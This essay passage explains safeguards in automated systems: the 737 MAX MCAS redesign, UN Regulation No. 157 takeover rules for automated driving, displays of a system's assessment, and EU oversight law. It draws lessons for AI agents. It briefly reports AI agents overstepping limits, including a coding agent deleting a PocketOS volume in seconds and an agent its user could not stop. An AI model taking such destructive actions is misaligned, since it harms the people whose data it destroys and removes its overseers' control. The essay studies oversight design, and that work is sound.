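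On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In its review of the aircraft, the US aviation regulator explains that false data from a single sensor had activated MCAS (FAA, 2020). The pilots could counter it with a switch, but MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switch. The repeated commands added up until the pilots could no longer counter them with the control column alone.

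On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair had left the sensor miscalibrated. The aircraft's computers could detect a broken circuit, but not a bent or miscalibrated sensor, so they marked its readings as valid. The data MCAS received showed that the angle was too high. A different threshold would not have solved the problem, as with the Turkish Airlines altimeter.

The redesigned software compares the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. Boeing chose the limit to allow for normal differences between the two sides of the aircraft. Switching MCAS off is a sensible response because, with only two readings, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. It is acceptable only because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft's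 behaviour in a stall with MCAS on and off.

The comparison would miss a fault that shifted both sensors by the same amount, because they would still agree, as the two positions did on the Royal Majesty. And if the computers detect that one sensor's circuit has failed, MCAS continues on the other sensor alone, without a comparison. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable.

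Boeing therefore also limited how much damage a false reading could do. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle becomes high, and it must stop while the pilots still have enough control to fly safely. These limits work even if both sensors are wrong. For a coding agent, the equivalent is an access token that can't delete volumes.

The evidence for the redesign is analysis and tests, including more than 4,000 hours of flight and simulator testing by Boeing. This is good evidence that the software handles the faults engineers thought of. The FAA's review took more than 22 months and the full-time work of more than 40 people. Many software checks, such as looking up whether a volume is in use or observing a command's effects in a sandbox, take far less work.

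### When nobody answers

A referral is a safeguard only if the system has to wait for the answer. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a referral suspends the agent until a person or another authorised reviewer responds, so silence never counts as approval. Similarly, OpenShell freezes the agent if the supervisor program disconnects.

Software can usually wait with little harm, though an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. A car on a motorway can't simply stop, and *UN Regulation No. 157* sets out what it must do instead. The regulation covers automated lane keeping, where the car steers and controls its own speed on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. According to the United Nations, it took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57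 parties.

The amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) requires the car to issue a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over, in situations such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. Any film or game on the car's own screens must then stop at once. If the driver doesn't respond, even because they are asleep, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, typically by coming to a stop.

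Where the car stops also matters, because a stationary car in a fast lane is a hazard. The amended regulation raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h, but only for cars that can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

Parts of the regulation limit reliance on the car's own assessment. After a collision that a careful driver would notice and that requires a response under traffic law, the car must respond, for example by stopping, and demand a takeover. A similar rule might have kept the Cruise taxi from driving on. In an ordinary lane change, if the car detects nothing approaching from behind in the next lane, it must assume that a vehicle is just beyond sensor range, travelling at up to 30 km/h above the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower. By contrast, the A330's stall warning stayed off when data was missing, as if there were no danger.

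However, detection still depends on the car. It must check itself continuously for faults, and after each start it must confirm that it has detected an object at least as far away as its declared sensor range. These checks can reveal a dirty or broken sensor, but not software that misinterprets a good image from a working one. If the car fails to recognise roadworks, it issues no transition demand, so the minimum risk manoeuvre that would follow an unanswered demand never begins.

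Fully driverless vehicles have no driver to take over. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for them in June 2026. Manufacturers must monitor and report how the vehicles perform in use, and the vehicles must store safety-relevant data. These records could help investigators find cases where a car should have stopped but didn't, provided somebody also examines trips that didn't end in a crash.

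### Showing the system's current assessment

If a system clearly displays its assessment, people can correct a mistake before it causes harm. A coding agent about to delete a volume might display the label "staging volume" beside it, along with the host's record of which services use it. PocketOS staff could have spotted that the label contradicted the record, if someone had been watching and had more than nine seconds to react. Displays therefore work best with a fixed trigger or an enforced delay.

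The 737 MAX shows how easily such a display can end up missing. Boeing intended every aircraft to warn its pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Since the redesign, a disagreement between the sensors disables MCAS and also triggers the warning on every aircraft.

Yan similarly recommends that the agent program show next to each written rule whether a built-in control enforces it, and label unenforced rules as advice. This would take little work and would correct a developer's false belief about what the program will block. Nobody has yet tested whether developers would respond by adding the missing controls.

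Displays can also mislead. In the wildlife-camera experiment, people who saw a model's wrong prediction with no sign of its uncertainty did worse than guessing. Showing facts that a person can check, such as the services attached to a volume, is therefore better than showing only the system's conclusion. The person also needs a way to act on those facts. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. Summer Yue was in this position when she could not stop her agent from her phone.

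### Duties under EU law

Two EU laws provide for human involvement even when the system does not flag a need for it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

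A rejected borrower can therefore start a review even if the system had no doubts about the case. This addresses silent misses when the person harmed notices and complains. It doesn't help people who never learn that an automated system decided their case, and it wouldn't have covered the PocketOS deletion, which was not a decision about a person.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed a gap in the protection given by Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving an automated credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An organisation therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having a person review the score, if that person nearly always follows it. The same reasoning might apply to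 a score that determines which cases a person sees, but the court did not rule on that.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. It doesn't generally require a person to review each decision, so a system that chooses which decisions to refer to a person could still comply. The Act comes close to a fixed trigger for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

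Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 would apply to listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty may therefore bind a particular provider later than the original date.

Article 6(3) can remove the duty altogether. Even if a system falls under a listed use, its provider may conclude that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Systems that profile people always remain high-risk. Under the 2024 text, the provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can demand the documentation and challenge the conclusion. But the provider makes the first assessment, and it has less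 work to do if it finds no significant risk.

The Act's preamble lists finding duplicates among a large number of applications as an example of a narrow procedural task. This is usually harmless, but if the software wrongly discards an application as a duplicate, no official will consider it, and Article 14 does not require that anyone be able to catch the mistake.
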